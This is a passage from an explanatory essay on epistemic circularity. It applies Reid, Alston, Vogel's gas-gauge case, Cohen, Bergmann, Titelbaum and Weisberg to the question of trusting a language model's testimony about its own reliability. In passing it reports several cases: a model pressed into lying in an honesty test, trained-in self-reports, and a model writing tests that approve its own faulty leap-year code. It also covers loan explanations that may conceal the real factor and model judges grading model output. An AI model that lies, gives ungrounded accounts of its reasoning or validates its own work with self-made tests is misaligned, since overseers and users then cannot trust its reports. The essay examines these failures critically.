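# Epistemic circularity in judging an AI system's reliability from its own testimony

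## What it means to judge a source by its own word

A defence of a source's reliability is epistemically circular when it relies on premises that one accepts only by trusting that source. In his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid remarked that if people doubt whether a man is honest, it is ridiculous to settle the matter by asking him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* points out that an honest man and a liar would both answer yes, so the answer does not resolve the doubt.

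Reid was concerned with human reason as well as with liars. He held that nobody can prove reason trustworthy, because anyone who weighs the proof has to use reason to do it. Descartes had tried to prove it by arguing that a God who does not deceive exists, and concluding that we can trust the faculties God gave us. Reid replied that if our faculties mislead us, they may have misled Descartes in that argument.

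People now put Reid's question to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user can ask a model whether its medical answers are sound and get a fluent reply. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which researchers press a model into giving a false answer and then ask it whether it lied. The reply is informative because the researchers already know the answer was false and want to see only whether the model admits it. A user who gets the same reply without knowing this is relying, like Reid's questioner, on the word of the source whose honesty is in question.

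### Where a model's sentences come from

Developers build a language model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they feed a neural network a huge amount of text from books, web pages and code, and adjust it until it predicts well which token (a word-sized piece of text) comes next. The result, called a base model, only continues text. Šekrst (2026) notes in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a base model may follow a question with another question, since that often happens in the text it learned from.

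Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on a small set of sample dialogues in which an assistant answers a user well. Šekrst gives a typical size of about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining. Annotators then compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind.

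Šekrst observes that no one checks the model's internal states at any point in post-training. A sentence such as "I double-check my arithmetic" can therefore become a habitual output because it appeared in the sample dialogues or because annotators liked it, whether or not the model double-checks anything. Šekrst traced one family of such sentences, claims about being or not being conscious, through the training data of two sets of openly published models. The stock denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the curated dialogues. The models were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Šekrst does not extend the result to the largest commercial systems. By the same argument, a denial that developers trained into a model is no better as evidence than an affirmation they trained into it. This also applies to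 modesty about performance. If a model appends "I can make mistakes" to every medical answer because its training rewarded the phrase, the warning does not help a reader find the mistaken answers.

### Reliability at what, and under which conditions

The reliability of a source is the proportion of its outputs that are true, for a stated kind of question under stated conditions. Without both qualifications, the number means little. Suppose a model correctly answers 98% of 900 arithmetic questions and 40% of 100 questions about local tenancy law. Its overall score is 92%, but a tenant who trusts its legal answers because of that score will be wrong more often than not.

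The American philosopher William Alston ran into the same difficulty with human perception. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) points out that someone who sees a tree and believes there is a tree ahead is forming a belief about a tree, about a nearby tree, and about the physical surroundings in general, and that people may be reliable to a different degree at each. Alston also restricts the conditions that count. Sense perception is reliable, on his definition, if the beliefs people form by it, in the kinds of situation they typically find themselves in, "are or would be generally true". Errors in a world run by a deceiving demon therefore don't make it unreliable. The phrase "would be" makes reliability a tendency, and a past record is only evidence of that tendency. A model that has answered 200 test questions also has some degree of reliability on the questions nobody thought to ask.

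Philosophers use "testimony" for any case in which one person tells another something, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*. The discussion of circularity extends the term to anything a source conveys that someone might believe because the source conveyed it, including a fuel gauge's reading or a model's answer. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, gives a rough test for when a person is trusting testimony: the person believes something on the basis that the source said it, and has no other good reason to believe it. If a model outputs that 17 times 23 is 391 and the user does the multiplication, the user is not trusting testimony, because the calculation gives the user another good reason to believe the answer.

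The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes hearers as depending on both the reliability and the sincerity of others, often strangers. A reliable speaker gets things right, and a sincere one says what they believe to be right. A sincere speaker who is often wrong and a well-informed liar are both poor sources, but they call for different remedies.

Applying the distinction to a program takes care because it is unclear what a model's sincere opinion would be. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) offers a working definition. A model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt presses it to deceive, provided that this answer is consistent with its replies to related questions. Accuracy is then the match between this belief and the known facts, and honesty is the match between the belief and what the model outputs when the prompt gives it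 a reason to mislead. The word "belief" is debatable, but the procedure is sound in one important respect, because the researchers never ask the model to vouch for its own honesty. They compare the model's two answers with each other and check the first against facts they know independently.

The doubt about the man in Reid's example concerns his sincerity, while a fuel gauge can only be doubted for its competence. A language model can lack either, and its testimony about itself is weak evidence for a different reason in each case. An insincere source will give whatever report serves the deception. An incompetent one may be sincere and still approve its own errors, because whatever produced the errors also reviews them. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) makes this second point about current self-checking methods, which cannot detect the errors a model makes consistently.

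### Circular without repeating the conclusion

Consider a short argument that a user might give for trusting a model:

1. On Monday the model answered that aspirin interacts with warfarin, and it does.
2. On Tuesday the model answered that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and it can.
3. So the model answers questions about medicines reliably.

Two cases give little support, but the user could add two hundred more. Replacing the first line with "The model answers questions about medicines reliably" makes the conclusion one of the premises. This is logical circularity, which is easy to see in the written argument. The argument is valid, because any statement follows from itself, but it can't establish anything.

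The original version has no such defect in its wording, but it may still be circular, depending on how the user learned that "and it does" and "and it can" are true. If the user looked up both facts in a pharmacology reference, the argument is not circular. If the user took the model's word for them, the premises are only as reliable as the model, whose reliability was in question. Alston called this epistemic circularity. A person who uses the argument to establish its conclusion is already taking that conclusion to be true, explicitly or in practice, although it is not among the premises. One sign he gave is that the user, if pressed long enough on why the premises are true, will have to appeal to the model's reliability. Another is that a person who really doubted the model could not rationally accept the argument, because that person would doubt the premises too.

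Two people can give the same argument, word for word, while only one of them argues in a circle. A reader therefore can't tell whether an argument based on a published accuracy figure is circular without knowing where the answer key came from.

Alston's example was sense perception. If someone claims to have seen a goldfinch outside the kitchen window and a second person looks to confirm it, the second person is using sense perception to check sense perception. A camera does not avoid this, because someone has to look at the photographs, and if another instrument reads the photographs, someone has to look at its output. Alston called a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to draw on that source, and he thought it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are all basic.

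People can check most answers from a language model without relying on the model. They can do the sum, run the program, open the reference book or wait for the blood test. Circularity is therefore usually avoidable with models, though it may not be with perception, and someone who argues in a circle about a model has usually skipped a check they could have made with some effort. Philosophers disagree about the harder question of whether circular support is worth anything when no other support exists.

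### Three ways of taking a model's word

People rely on a model's outputs to judge the model in at least three ways, some more obviously circular than others.

The most direct way to judge a model by its own word is to believe what it outputs about itself. For example, a nurse asks a chatbot whether its dosage advice is dependable, gets the answer yes, and relies on the advice. Philosophers call this self-verification. Barnett illustrates it with Raymond, a visitor to an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one wrongly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a man whether he is a knight and believes him when he says yes, though a knave would have given the same reply. A model's output about itself can also concern things other than its reliability. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) collects cases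 in which models output claims to be unbiased, ignorant of sensitive facts, and even in love. In 2022, a Google engineer published conversations in which the output of LaMDA, the company's dialogue model, described a deep fear of being switched off.

A second practice is to let the model score its own past answers. This is bootstrapping, which means building a source's track record using its own outputs as the answer key. In a well-known philosophical example, a driver named Roxanne does this when she checks her gas gauge against its own readings. Bootstrapping is easy to miss in software. Suppose a model writes a program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, and then writes the program's tests, including one that expects 1900 to be a leap year. Every test passes, even though 1900 was not a leap year. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the general pattern: tests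 from the process that wrote the code confirm that the program does what the model expected, which may differ from what it should do. Such tests do check that the program behaves as the model specified, and they catch plenty of slips, but they cannot catch a mistake in the specification that the model carried over into the expected answers.

The remaining practice is to accept the model's explanation of what it did. Suppose a lender uses a model to screen applications, asks why it rejected one, and gets the reply that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income. That may be the reason, or it may just be the kind of sentence that usually follows a question about a rejected loan, when the applicant's postcode actually tipped the decision. Atkinson and colleagues call a model's report about itself accurate if it matches what the model does, and grounded if it arises from the process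 it describes. They reserve the word introspection for reports that are both. The lender's model could give an accurate explanation by luck, if it did weigh debts but would have produced the same sentence had it weighed postcodes. An auditor who compared only that one explanation with that one decision could not detect this.

Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before giving an answer. A reader can check this reasoning step by step, like a proof, in which case it hardly matters what produced it. Reading it as a record of how the model reached its answer, however, again means trusting the model's testimony. The steps can be correct even if the model reached its answer some other way.

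Judging reliability gets more complicated with a model judge, a language model used to grade a model's outputs, sometimes its own. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that when one model passes a claim to another and then treats the verdict as an observation, the claim gains standing from the same type of process that produced it, and that a stronger second model does not fix this. This argument resembles Alston's point about the camera, but the paper's blanket conclusion goes too far. If someone has tested the judge on questions with known answers, and its errors differ from those of the model it grades, its verdict is evidence, much as a second doctor's opinion is. The problem is accepting the verdict when neither condition has been established. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) includes Claude's own analysis of its statements about its inner states, and acknowledges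 that the analysis inherits every doubt about the original statements.

People rely on such testimony even though Reid's objection is easy to grasp, partly because self-report is, as Šekrst remarks, the easiest evidence about a machine to gather and cite. Fluency also encourages this reliance. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that even correct answers can train people to mistake a fluent completion for a warranted belief.

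The better reason is that checking can be hard. According to Atkinson and colleagues, this happens when the output is too long or complicated for a person to understand, the behaviour is too rare to observe, or the claim concerns reasoning that takes place entirely inside the model. Among people the difficulty is easy to exaggerate, and the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker disputes the claim that hearers generally cannot get independent confirmation that a speaker is trustworthy. With a model, a user can often get such confirmation for short programs and textbook questions. A good record on those does not show that the model is reliable on a 50,000-line program that nobody has time to read, because reliability is relative to a kind of question, and being checkable makes a question different in kind from those people cannot check.

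## The philosophical dispute over circular track records

In 1986 Alston concluded that a circular track record can give someone a good reason to trust the senses. He later admitted that this does little to help anyone who wants to know which sources to trust.

### A track record for the senses

The argument Alston examined is a tally of perceptual beliefs:

1. On one occasion someone believed, from looking, that there was a tree ahead, and there was a tree ahead.
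2. On another occasion someone believed, from listening, that a dog was barking, and a dog was barking.
3. The same goes for, say, 97% of a large and carefully chosen sample of such beliefs.
4. So sense perception is a reliable source of belief.

The first two premises each have two halves. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva, 2016) works through a version in which a person tallies their own beliefs. The person can easily supply the first half, because they remember what they seemed to see. The second half, that a tree really was there, depends on their senses. The remaining steps combine the halves and generalise from the sample, and few critics object to those steps.

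Less direct arguments, which appeal to successful predictions or agreement among independent observers, also depend on the senses, since someone has to look at what happened and listen to what the observers report.

Alston then set out three conditions an argument must meet to justify its conclusion. The person using it must be justified in believing the premises, the premises must support the conclusion, and the inference must be able to give the conclusion justification that it did not already have. A circular argument seems unable to meet the third condition. If nobody could justifiably believe that there is a tree ahead without first justifiably believing that the senses are reliable, then using such beliefs to argue that the senses are reliable would add no justification for that conclusion.

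Alston denied that the belief about reliability has to come first. He proposed that a person who believes something because it appears so to the senses is justified in believing it, unless they have an overriding reason to think otherwise. A child who sees a dog by the door can justifiably believe that a dog is there without having wondered whether eyesight is reliable. The child still relies on eyesight in practice, so an argument from such beliefs to the reliability of eyesight remains circular. But that reliance needs no prior justification, so the premises can be justified before the conclusion is and can pass their justification on to it.

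Alston supported this with a regress argument. Suppose that seeing a tree is not enough to justify believing it is there, and that a person also needs justification for believing that such experiences are generally accurate. One can then ask why the experience and this extra belief are enough together, without a further belief that the combination leads to the truth. The demand for further beliefs either goes on forever or stops somewhere, and if it can stop, Alston saw no reason why it should not stop with the experience alone.

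The regress gives good reason to think that we must trust some sources without prior proof of their reliability, but it does not settle which ones. In his 1993 book *The Reliability of Sense Perception*, Alston conceded that people could defend crystal-ball gazing in the same way. A gazer who sees in the ball on Monday that a ship will dock on Thursday, and consults the ball on Friday to learn whether it did, can build an excellent record. If the ball is reliable, the record shows that it is, exactly as with the senses. Alston wrote that telling this to someone who wants to know which sources to trust is "to offer a stone instead of bread". Language models raise the same problem. A model that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 40% of the time will both score 100% when checked against their own answers, provided each gives the same answer twice.

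### Having a justification and convincing a doubter

Alston held that the circular argument justifies its conclusion but is little use to someone who wants to know whether the conclusion is true. These claims can look contradictory, but he reconciled them by distinguishing the state of being justified from the activity of justifying. For example, a woman may have excellent reasons to believe that a colleague is angry, from the way he looks and talks. She is justified in believing it even if she cannot say which cues gave him away and so could not win an argument about it.

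The track-record argument has a slightly different problem. A person can produce it, but it cannot persuade anyone who does not already trust the senses. Alston thought it could still help someone in the position of Descartes at the start of the *Meditations*, who goes on using his senses while wondering whether it is rational to do so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that "showing" something can mean either having a good argument for it from justified premises or giving an argument that a particular audience can accept. A circular argument might succeed in the first sense but fail in the second.

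Alston considered an objection to his own view. Someone using the argument may notice that they are assuming its conclusion, and lose faith in the argument. If it was good, why should understanding it better make it worse? Alston answered that it doesn't. The doubt may stop the person from drawing the conclusion, but if they do draw it, they have justified it, however unsure they feel.

Alston did accept one limit, that no belief can have what he called fully reflective justification. To have it, a person would have to justify the belief by argument, then justify every premise of that argument, and so on until nothing remained unexamined. With the senses, the person has to use the senses' reliability as an explicit premise within a few steps, and the circularity then becomes logical. Alston did not regard this as scepticism. He wrote that we can justify any one belief as firmly as we like,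 but can't also justify everything that supports it.

Lynch and Silva think the view has more serious drawbacks than this. They imagine Susan, who forms beliefs from her senses as most people do, and Sally, who on seeming to see a lake concludes that there is no lake and that she is living in a simulation. Sally always acts as if the lake were there, so she gets by well. When they compare notes, they realise that at least one of their methods must be unreliable. Susan, who has read Alston, constructs a track record for her method. She then sees that Sally could construct one just as easily, and she stops believing that her own method is reliable.

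Lynch and Silva say that nobody could blame Susan for withholding belief. They also say that a person can always be blamed for withholding belief from a claim they believe they have justification for, and Susan, as a convinced follower of Alston, believes she has it. One way to resolve this conflict is to deny that the circular argument justified anything in her situation. A defender of Alston could reply that Susan merely lost her nerve and was a little to blame for it. That reply is consistent, but Sally could say back to Susan anything Susan said to her.

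They also point out that people who share a society need to give one another reasons, and that a reason counts as given only if the other person can recognise it as one from their own standpoint. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic model has to satisfy patients and regulators who do not yet trust the model. If the hospital's sole argument works only for people who already trust the model, the hospital has given these patients and regulators no reason to trust it, even if Alston is right and the hospital's own belief is justified.

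### Roxanne and her gas gauge

Alston's defence fits naturally with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Briesen's *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* adds the usual condition that the believer must have no defeater, meaning a reason to give the belief up. For a reliabilist, the process must be reliable, but the believer doesn't have to know that it is.

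The philosopher Jonathan Vogel devised the case of Roxanne in 2000 to show that this requirement is too weak. Roxanne's car has a highly reliable gas gauge, but she has no reason to believe that it is reliable or that it isn't. She reasons as follows:

1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "full". Her eyesight is reliable, so this belief is justified.
2. She believes that the tank is full. The process that produced this belief is trusting the gauge, which is reliable because the gauge works. This belief is justified as well.
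3. She puts the two together and concludes that on this occasion the gauge was correct. Simple deduction is reliable.
4. The next day the gauge reads "¼", and she concludes in the same way that it was correct again. After ten days she has a record of ten correct readings and no errors.
5. She infers that the gauge is reliable. Generalising from a good track record is a reliable process too.

By reliabilist standards, Roxanne now justifiably believes that her gauge is reliable. Yet she never checked the fuel level independently. If the gauge had been stuck on "full", she would have gone through the same steps and been just as satisfied. A reliabilist can fairly reply that with a stuck gauge step 2 would be unreliable, so she would have no justification in that case. But her procedure could not help her find out which kind of gauge she has. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, objects to this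 sort of "no-lose" inquiry, which can only come out in the source's favour. Vogel concluded that reliabilism must be wrong, because it implies that Roxanne can justify her belief by a method that plainly teaches her nothing about the gauge.

The case is harder to explain away than Alston's. Nobody doubts the gauge, and Roxanne isn't trying to persuade anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this makes it difficult to blame the argument's failure on its inability to convince a sceptic. Instead, something seems wrong with Roxanne's own grounds.

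Some reliabilists accept the result and argue that Roxanne's reasoning is better than it looks. Briesen instead denies that it meets the reliabilist standard. People could apply the same procedure to any gauge, and it would often lead them to call a bad one reliable. Bootstrapping as a whole is therefore an unreliable process, so a reliabilist can reject its results.

Vogel had anticipated this and objected that every piece of reasoning belongs to many types, so one can always find a type under which it counts as unreliable. Briesen answers with the case of Smith, who looks out of a closed window and recognises a maple. The process behind her belief is very reliable if we describe it as recognising a maple by its look, but very unreliable if we describe it as identifying trees behind a solid obstruction. Reliabilists need a principled way to choose the right description for Smith, and Briesen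 argues that once they have it, they can use it for Roxanne.

Vogel's second objection was that reliabilists need circular reasoning to answer the sceptic. Briesen replies that they need it only against the sceptic who denies that we can justifiably believe our beliefs to be justified. Against the sceptic who denies that we have any justified beliefs about the world, reliabilists can deny that justification always requires evidence. Vogel also asked how a chain of reliable steps could be unreliable as a whole, and Briesen relies on other philosophers' work on induction to answer him.

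Briesen's defence depends on a missing theory of how to choose the type, which reliabilists have long struggled to supply. But his description of what is wrong with the procedure is useful even to people who are not reliabilists. If a software team marks a model against its own outputs, the relevant fact is how often that method approves bad models, and it approves every one that repeats its mistakes.

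### Cohen's wider target

Richard Fumerton had made a more sweeping charge in 1995. "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" he wrote, and he said the same of memory and induction. He took this to refute externalism, including reliabilism. Externalism is the view that facts a person may be unaware of, such as whether their eyes work properly, can determine whether their beliefs are justified. But a driver who can't trust Roxanne's gauge can use a dipstick, while someone who is told not to use memory to support memory has no other way to check it. One can therefore agree with Vogel about the gauge and still hesitate to accept Fumerton's conclusion.

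Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism. He used the label KR for the principle that a source can give a person knowledge only if the person knows the source is reliable. Any theory that rejects KR allows what he called basic knowledge, which a person gets from a source before knowing it is reliable. With enough basic knowledge, the person can then work out that the source is reliable, much as Roxanne did.

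Evidentialism holds that knowledge depends on having good evidence. On an evidentialist view that rejects KR, a man can know from a wet pavement that it rained last night, without knowing that wet pavements are a reliable sign of rain. Each morning for a month, he can note that the pavement was wet and that it had rained. He can then conclude that wet pavements are a reliable sign of rain, without ever checking a rain gauge or asking whether a street-cleaning lorry had wet the pavement. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* lists Alston, Fred Dretske, Alvin Goldman, Robert Nozick, John Pollock and Ernest Sosa among those who reject KR, so Cohen's argument applies to a good part of modern epistemology.

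Peter Markie's *Easy knowledge* (2005) does not accept the diagnosis. It keeps the view that there is basic knowledge and questions whether the bootstrapping case, as Cohen describes it, is possible.

Accepting KR does not remove the problem either, because KR requires a person to know that the source is reliable but does not require this knowledge to come first. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified together, by fitting into a system, so on their view a person could come to know the readings and the gauge's reliability at the same time. The philosopher James Van Cleve pointed out that this reasoning would be the same as Roxanne's except for the timing. One can exclude her reasoning only by requiring that a person know the source is reliable *before* learning anything from it.

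### Bootstrapping or scepticism

That stricter requirement leads to the ancient problem of the criterion. The Pyrrhonian sceptics noticed that people disagree about almost everything, and that settling a disagreement requires a way of telling true beliefs from false ones. But people also disagree about which way is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the problem for sources as two claims, each plausible on its own. The first is that to know that what a source delivers is true, one must first know that the source is reliable. The second is that to know that the source is reliable, one must first know that some of what it delivers is true.

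A second source can settle the question only if somebody has already vetted it with a third, which must itself be vetted, and so on. People have a limited number of sources, so they will eventually have to return to one they have already used, and these two claims together imply that nobody knows anything.

In his 2003 paper *Is Knowledge Easy—or Impossible?*, Van Cleve preferred to accept that people can gain knowledge by circular reasoning rather than conclude that knowledge is impossible. Barnett finds this view unattractive but concedes that we might have to accept it to avoid scepticism.

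Others have looked for a third option. Reid held that people know directly, by common sense, that their faculties are reliable, and he treated this as a first principle. But if we must know that common sense is reliable before we can learn anything from it, we have to use it to establish its own reliability, like followers who believe in a guru because he tells them to. Crispin Wright proposed that we are entitled to trust our faculties by default, without first having evidence for them. Alston at one stage defended relying on perception and memory on practical grounds, arguing that we could give them up only with extreme difficulty, if at all, and would have no better defence for whatever replaced them. The encyclopedia fairly replies that a sceptic can agree it is sensible to keep using our senses and still deny that we have any reason to think they give us the truth.

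Van Cleve's dilemma has force because we can only check perception, memory and reasoning by using them. It does not apply to most instruments. A driver can refuse to count a fuel gauge's own readings as evidence that it is reliable without becoming a sceptic, because she can use a dipstick, or fill the tank and see how much it takes.

### Sosa's levels and Bergmann's doubter

Ernest Sosa tried to make circularity less troubling by distinguishing two levels of knowledge. Animal knowledge requires only a true belief from a reliable source or ability. Reflective knowledge also requires a coherent view of one's own sources that explains why they are trustworthy. According to a review of his book *Reflective Knowledge*, Sosa thinks a person lacks something if their best answer to whether they know a thing is "Maybe I do and maybe I don't." He holds that we may use our faculties to build the wider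 view this person lacks, and that doing so is not viciously circular.

Cohen and Van Cleve both replied that this makes reflective knowledge too easy as well. Bootstrapping gives Roxanne animal knowledge that her gauge is reliable, and once she adds that belief to the rest, she also has the coherent view she needs for reflective knowledge. Battaly (2012), in *Sosa's reflective knowledge*, argues that circularity is still damaging because it prevents us from distinguishing reliable practices from unreliable ones and guiding ourselves towards the reliable ones. Alston raised the same worry about the crystal ball, and Sosa's two levels of knowledge do not remove it, since a devoted crystal gazer can also have a coherent view on which the ball is reliable.

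Michael Bergmann drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable circularity differently, according to whether the person seriously doubts the source. On his view, such a doubt is a defeater for everything that comes from the source. Someone who suspects that their colour vision is faulty can't remove the suspicion by looking at a tomato and judging that it is red, because the doubt already undermines that judgement. Bergmann calls this circularity malignant. When the person has no such doubt, he thinks circular reasoning can be benign and can yield knowledge. *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006) notes how much his defence relies on the claim that people rarely doubt their own faculties in ordinary life.

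Roxanne is a problem for this view because she has no doubts about her gauge, even though she has never found out whether it works. Lynch and Silva describe Bergmann's malignant cases a little more broadly, to include people who *should* doubt the source. That might cover Roxanne, if a driver ought to question a gauge she knows nothing about. But if ignorance alone requires doubt, Bergmann's position comes close to the demand that people establish a source's reliability before they trust it, which he wanted to avoid.

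### Whether a machine counts as a faculty

For a language model, much of this can be settled without deciding who is right about the senses. Anyone who has used a chatbot for long has seen it give a false answer, and many chatbots carry a notice that their answers may be wrong, so their users either doubt them or should. Bergmann's account is among the more permissive about circular reasoning, but even it implies that a model's own outputs can't restore a user's justification for trusting the model when the user has such doubts or should have them.

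This still leaves the user who has never seen a model make a mistake and has no particular reason to expect one. Here Barnett distinguishes a person's own faculties from outside sources, such as other people and fuel gauges. He holds that we may believe an outside source only if we already have independent justification for thinking it reliable. He suggests that our own faculties are exempt from this. If so, he can say that Roxanne was wrong to believe the gauge on the very first day, while a person who uses perception to check perception need not be making the same mistake.

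Reid would have objected, since his remark about asking a man whether he is honest puts reason on a par with a witness. Barnett rejects the comparison, but he only sketches his argument in this paper and develops it more fully elsewhere. Alston's practical defence of perception gives some independent support for treating reason and witnesses differently. Someone who stopped trusting their own reasoning would have no way to decide what to do next, whereas someone who stops trusting a gauge still has eyes, memory and common sense. A language model is like the gauge in this respect, because a person has to read and understand its answer and can then decide whether to believe it.

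Even if a model has faculties and beliefs in the sense these philosophers intend, and uses those faculties to recheck its own arithmetic as a person does, any special right to rely on them would belong to the model and would not pass to the user. Similarly, a man can rely on his own memory of locking his front door, but a neighbour who takes his word for it needs some reason to think that he is honest and not forgetful.

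### When only the model can check

The distinction is easy to apply to short sums, which the user can redo by hand. It is harder to apply when the user seems to have no other way to check the answer. A law firm might give a model two million emails and ask whether any of them show that a supplier knew about a faulty part. If the model answers that none do, the obvious way to check is to run it again, because the firm has a month and no team of people could read the emails in that time. The model may then look like one of Alston's basic sources, whose reliability people can support only by using them.

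The firm could also check the model independently by having its lawyers read 2,000 emails drawn at random and compare their verdicts with the model's. Because the sample comes from the same collection, it would not test the model on an easier kind of question. But it might not reveal whether the model had missed any incriminating emails, which is what the firm most wants to know. If the model missed five among the two million, the sample would have only about a one in 200 chance of including any of them. The firm would do better to write fifty incriminating emails, hide them in the collection, and count how many the model finds, though its invented emails might be more obvious than the real ones.

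Suppose that none of this is possible, and that the model really is the firm's only source. Barnett's version of the Roxanne case already covers this situation. She can't see into the tank or remember whether she filled it recently, and her only information about the fuel comes from the gauge. Her ten readings still do nothing to establish that the gauge works. An instrument does not become a faculty like perception or reasoning by being the only source on a question. We depend on those faculties for practically every question we can ask, whereas the firm depends on the model for this one, and it can tell its client that it does not know the answer.

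A firm might lose that option if it handed over so much of its work to models that it could no longer operate without them. Alston's practical defence would then begin to apply, and it might be reasonable for the firm to keep using them. But the sceptic could still reply that being unable to do without a source is no evidence that its claims are true.

The firm need not ignore the model's answer altogether. Barnett accepts that an untested source can have some influence on us. On his view, confidence in its answers can rise with its expected reliability, which is the average of the reliabilities it might have, weighted by how probable each is. Good results on similar searches could therefore give the lawyers some confidence in this one, as long as somebody checked those results by other means.

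*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* goes further in the model's favour. The paper says it is foolish to let a crystal ball confirm its own reliability, and dogmatic to trust a witness solely because the witness claims to be reliable. But it argues that when a witness gives a long and detailed account, a critical listener may use that account to judge how reliable the witness is. The lawyers could do something similar by asking the model to quote the emails it came closest to selecting and explain why it rejected each one. Using their own knowledge of the products and people, they might notice that it had misread a product code or confused two people with the same surname. On a subject they knew nothing about, they could only look for contradictions within the model's account, and they would find none if the model made the same mistake throughout.

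## Explanations of what goes wrong in bootstrapping

Few philosophers think that Roxanne learns anything about her gas gauge by trusting each reading, scoring it as correct and generalising from the score, but philosophers disagree about where she goes wrong. Some object to the investigation as a whole, because it could not have found the gauge unreliable. Others blame a particular step but disagree about which one.

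### An investigation nobody can lose

Titelbaum starts from an old idea, that an investigation can support a claim only if it could also have undermined it. He finds the idea in Karl Popper's view that a theory is testable only if it is falsifiable, and traces it back to Francis Bacon. To make it exact, he imagines a person who knows that she will investigate a claim and be finished by a definite time. Her investigation is "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

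1. Before she starts, she has no justification for believing the claim.
2. She knows in advance that she will have no justification for believing the claim false when she finishes.
3. She knows in advance that, if the claim is true, she will have justification for believing it when she finishes.

Whether an investigation is no-lose depends on what the investigator knows beforehand. Someone who drills for oil directly above a deposit is bound to find it, but her investigation is not no-lose, because for all she knows when she starts, the hole will be dry, and a dry hole would count against there being oil there.

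Titelbaum's example of a no-lose investigation is set at the court of the King of England. Italian noblemen have brought a jester, Giacomo, and the King has heard from an unreliable source that Giacomo is a great seducer. To find out, the King orders him to entertain the court with tales of his conquests. Under the order, Giacomo must tell true tales if the rumour is true and invent tales that sound just as real if it is false. He will obey, since the penalty for disobedience is death and some of the Italians know the truth about him. Giacomo tells tales all evening. The rumour happens to be true, and so is every tale.

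If the King may believe each tale, he can deduce that Giacomo is a seducer. Titelbaum finds this absurd because the King has simply ordered favourable evidence. He knew when he gave the order that he would hear the same sort of tales whatever the truth was.

Roxanne is in the same position if she is a reliabilist and can foresee her own reasoning. She knows before the first day that she will end with a perfect record for the gauge, whatever the needle does. On her theory, if the gauge works, this record will justify her in believing that it does. Titelbaum concludes that a theory of justification that allows this is false.

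He also works out which theories can rule out no-lose investigations. One way is to hold that people can always tell when they lack justification for something. Suppose such a person finishes a no-lose investigation without justification for the claim. She can tell that she lacks it, and she knows that she would have it by now if the claim were true, so she can infer that the claim is false. The second condition says this will not happen, so she must finish with justification. But she could have worked all this out before she started, so she already had justification then, and the first condition fails. No-lose investigations are therefore impossible on this view. Reliabilists can't adopt it, because they hold that justification can depend on facts about how a gauge works that the driver doesn't know.

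Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and rejected it. He pointed out that a person who asks herself whether she is conscious cannot get the answer no, yet she surely knows that she is conscious. Titelbaum replies that this case fails his first condition. Anyone able to look into the question already has justification for believing that she is conscious, so there was no earlier time when she lacked it.

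*The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping* (Melchior 2020) raises a harder problem by distinguishing checking from knowing. If a method would lead us to call the gauge reliable whether or not the gauge worked, the method is no use for checking it, but that doesn't mean the method can never give anyone knowledge. Melchior thinks we all came to trust our senses by a complicated kind of bootstrapping. Infants form beliefs about the world in their first year, but children can't think of themselves as having senses that might mislead them until they are about four. When they later conclude that their senses work, they rely on what they have seen and heard.

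A child's reasoning does not meet Titelbaum's conditions, because the child does not plan this inquiry or foresee how it will end. The reasoning of a driver who has never thought about what her record will look like does not meet them either. Titelbaum gives a good reason to reject theories that would let a well-informed Roxanne gain support for her gauge's reliability without risking evidence against it, but he says less about what the ordinary Roxanne did wrong.

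### No Feedback

Jonathan Weisberg looked for the fault in the bootstrapper's reasoning. His *Bootstrapping in General* (2010) proposes a rule, No Feedback, for arguments in which a person infers intermediate conclusions from her evidence and then uses them to infer a final conclusion. Such an argument fails if the evidence alone would not make the final conclusion probable enough to accept.

People easily lose track of risk in such arguments. Suppose that 80% of patients with a certain rash have an allergy, and that 80% of people with the allergy have an allergic parent, compared with 10% of people without it. Suppose also that the rash has no other connection with the parents. A doctor who sees the rash, concludes that the patient has the allergy, and then treats that as established will put the chance of an allergic parent at 80%. Given only the rash, the chance is 66% (80% of 80%, plus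 10% of the remaining 20%). If her threshold for accepting a conclusion is 75%, she will accept that the patient has an allergic parent only because she treated the allergy as established, which added no evidence.

Roxanne's evidence is ten needle positions. She infers ten fuel levels from these, then that the gauge was right ten times, and finally that it is reliable. Without the inferred fuel levels, she has only readings such as "full" and "¼", which a broken gauge could also have shown. The needle positions do not make it probable that the gauge works, so No Feedback rules out her last step. If she had used a dipstick each day, its measurements would have been part of her evidence and would have supported the conclusion directly. Briesen borrows No Feedback for part of his answer to Vogel.

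The rule also covers people who already have some reason to trust their source. Barnett adapts an example of Weisberg's in which Charles knows that his barometer is reliable but not whether it is perfect. He takes a hundred readings at face value, scores them all as correct, and concludes that the barometer is perfect. Since he knew it was reliable, one can't object that he shouldn't have trusted it at all. But he would have given a fairly good barometer the same perfect score, so the hundred readings on their own do not favour perfection.

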